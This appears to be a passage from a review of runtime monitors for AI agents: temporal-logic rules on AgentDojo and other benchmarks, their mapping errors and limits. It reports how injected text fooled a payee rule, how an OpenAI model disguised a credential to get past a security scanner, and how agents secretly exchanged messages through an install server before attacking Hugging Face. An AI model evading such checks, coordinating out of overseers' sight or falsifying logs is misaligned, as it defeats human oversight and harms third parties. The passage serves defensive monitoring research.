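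The monitor records known_payee(p) when account p appears as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The supplier's account meets this condition, but the attacker's does not. Checking only the name of the last call would not distinguish the two runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could write the same check in ordinary code that stores earlier payees. The formula's advantage is that people can read it and reuse it without rewriting the program that evaluates it.

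They tested a similar rule for e-mail in AgentDojo's office tasks, which allows messages only to addresses that have appeared in earlier contact details.

| Tasks and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office, any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
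| Office, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The improvement in banking was measured on only 25 harmless runs, but it also appears in 700 harmless runs pooled from all the recorded models, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

The gain is still modest in practice. With one successful attack in 1,000 banking runs, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.18 to 0.29 percent. When Kekatos and colleagues combined both specific rules with the other general ones, the false alarm rate over all AgentDojo tasks fell only from 29.0 to 24.2 percent, because many harmless runs also triggered another rule. The payee rule also cannot distinguish a fraudulent transfer from an honest first payment to a new supplier. If the log contained an approval for that payment, it would settle the question.

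### Approvals and times that nobody recorded

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o contains an explicit approval, so for these traces "delete nothing without an earlier approval" means the same as "delete nothing". A plain list of risky tools would give the same verdicts as the temporal rule, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. Their main detection rates therefore provide little evidence about the value of temporal logic.

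Better record-keeping alone would not help. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets a chance to approve a step the agent proposes. STAC has more conversation, but a search of the users' messages found words of permission in 39 of its 483 chains, and they came before the harmful step in only three.

The customer-service conversations in τ-bench differ because their policy requires the agent to ask permission before it changes anything. The simulated customers send about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5 percent), one of these messages gives permission before such a change. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks a rule about approvals would catch. Kamath and colleagues' additional τ-bench tasks with malicious customers are a small step towards a collection with both approvals and labelled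 attacks.

The three attack collections also contain no timestamps, so a monitor cannot check whether an approval is more than 24 hours old. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs to test timed rules. In one, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent but reported a violation when the same export came after 48 hours. These logs show that the monitor evaluates time limits correctly, but they don't measure how often agents break them.

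For future collections, they propose twelve fields for every event:

- what happened: time, actor, tool, action, object and recipient;
- where the information came from: its source and how far to trust it;
- what the event belongs to: an approval number and a session number;
- what changed: the state before and the state after.

The framework that runs an agent has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. An approval number is useful only if a person had the chance to approve something.

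### Mistakes in the event mapping

The keyword search also caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues had included "ack" to find acknowledgements, but "Slack" contains those letters too, so the tools for inviting people to a Slack workspace and removing them counted as approvals. The runs contained 595 calls to these tools, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. The program misclassified get_most_recent_transactions, which only reads data, as a tool that moves money.

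Correcting these errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered the false alarm rate from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. The researchers made the corrections after checking their first results, and they report both sets of figures.

Even the corrected program classified only 47 of the 54 hand-labelled tools correctly. When Kekatos and colleagues used the hand-made labels instead, detection rose to 79.9 percent, but the false alarm rate also rose, to 43.9 percent, because the better mapping identified more risky actions in both attacks and ordinary work. A low false alarm rate can therefore result from a mapping that misses risky actions.

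### When the log contains other people's text

An agent's log includes e-mails, web pages and documents written by outsiders. If the observer takes its facts from the log, an outsider may be able to supply a false one. Modgil and colleagues' precaution of agreeing in advance who reports each fact is therefore relevant here too.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the payee and recipient rules by adding untrusted text that made the attacker's account or address look familiar. The first version of the rules then let through 94 percent of the banking attacks and 99 percent of the office attacks it had previously flagged. The failure was in the observer alone and did not involve the language model.

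They then counted an account or address as known only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. After this change, the added text altered none of the verdicts, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The repair covers only the kind of attack they tested. It does not help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup or can insert a false lookup into the log. The two versions gave identical results when the log was not attacked, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

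### Can a fixed list of rules cover varied attacks?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, proposes a mathematical limit on how many attacks an LTL monitor can catch. Suppose attacks follow distinct patterns, and p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the commonest pattern, p₂ the share for the next, and so on. A monitor with n rules then satisfies:

share of attacks caught ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

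For example, if the three most common patterns account for 40, 20 and 10 percent of attacks, three rules can catch at most 70 percent. If 30 other patterns account for 1 percent each, the monitor needs 23 rules to catch 90 percent.

The proof of Zhang's theorem is a simple count that assumes the rules do not change, each attack belongs to only one pattern, and each rule catches only one pattern. A pattern is a trigger followed within a few calls by a particular harmful step. Many useful rules break the third assumption. For example, a single rule against paying unknown payees can catch a transfer that follows a balance check, one that follows a profile lookup, and one that the agent schedules for later, provided the event mapping reports all three as transfers. The theorem therefore does not limit temporal monitors in general.

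Zhang also tested a monitor with eight rules, derived from attacks on gpt-4o-mini, on eight models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Calculated limit | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 98% | 75% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 97% | 69% |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 79% | 25% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 27% | 6% |

The monitor did worse on models whose attacks took more varied forms, with a correlation of −0.87 between variety and the share caught. But the test covered only eight models, and all the tasks came from AgentDojo. The paper's limit on the share of attacks that eight rules can catch is supposed to apply to all attacks, but Zhang took the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed. For gemini-2.5-flash, the seven largest groups contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks, so eight rules could catch at least 40 percent of them, which contradicts the stated limit of 27 percent.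 The paper's formula also lacks the "not" needed for a prohibition, so it requires the harmful step to follow the trigger.

New rules derived from gemini-2.5-flash's own attacks caught no more than the old ones. Zhang attributes this to the 27 percent limit, but the monitor caught only 6 percent, so it had room to improve. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a short list of specific sequences may work on one model and fail on another.

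### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

Published information about monitors in use comes mainly from the companies that run them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for hours or days. In one case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Its steps together got round the restriction, even though each could look acceptable alone.

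OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a security boundary. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

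Like the formal monitors, this one considers the history of a run as well as the next call. However, OpenAI describes no written rules that determine its verdicts, so outsiders cannot work out in advance what it will flag. It may recognise workarounds that no rule writer had thought of. OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rate, and the recreated runs did not always unfold as the originals had. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

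### Agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a given weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server meant for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI. The investigation's data did not include all of the activity.

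OpenAI had monitors that could have examined these runs, but they were not running on the evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the monitors look for signs of deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in an agent's written reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity. They do not check formal rules, but a rule monitor would also have missed the attack if nobody had connected it to these runs.

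Even with a connection, detection would have depended on which events the observer recorded. The agents could leave messages using the same permissions they needed to install software, so an observer that labeled every request to the server "install software" would have recorded nothing unusual. A law against communication also concerns two agents, so separate observers would have had to combine their traces.

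The incident also raises doubts about the logs a monitor relies on. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were false in places, on a small scale, because the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different logs.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after improving the monitor with what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models use tools.

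People also received warnings at the time. An internal team noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool sent OpenAI an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitor's false alarm rate, which OpenAI has not published, determines how often that would interrupt harmless work.
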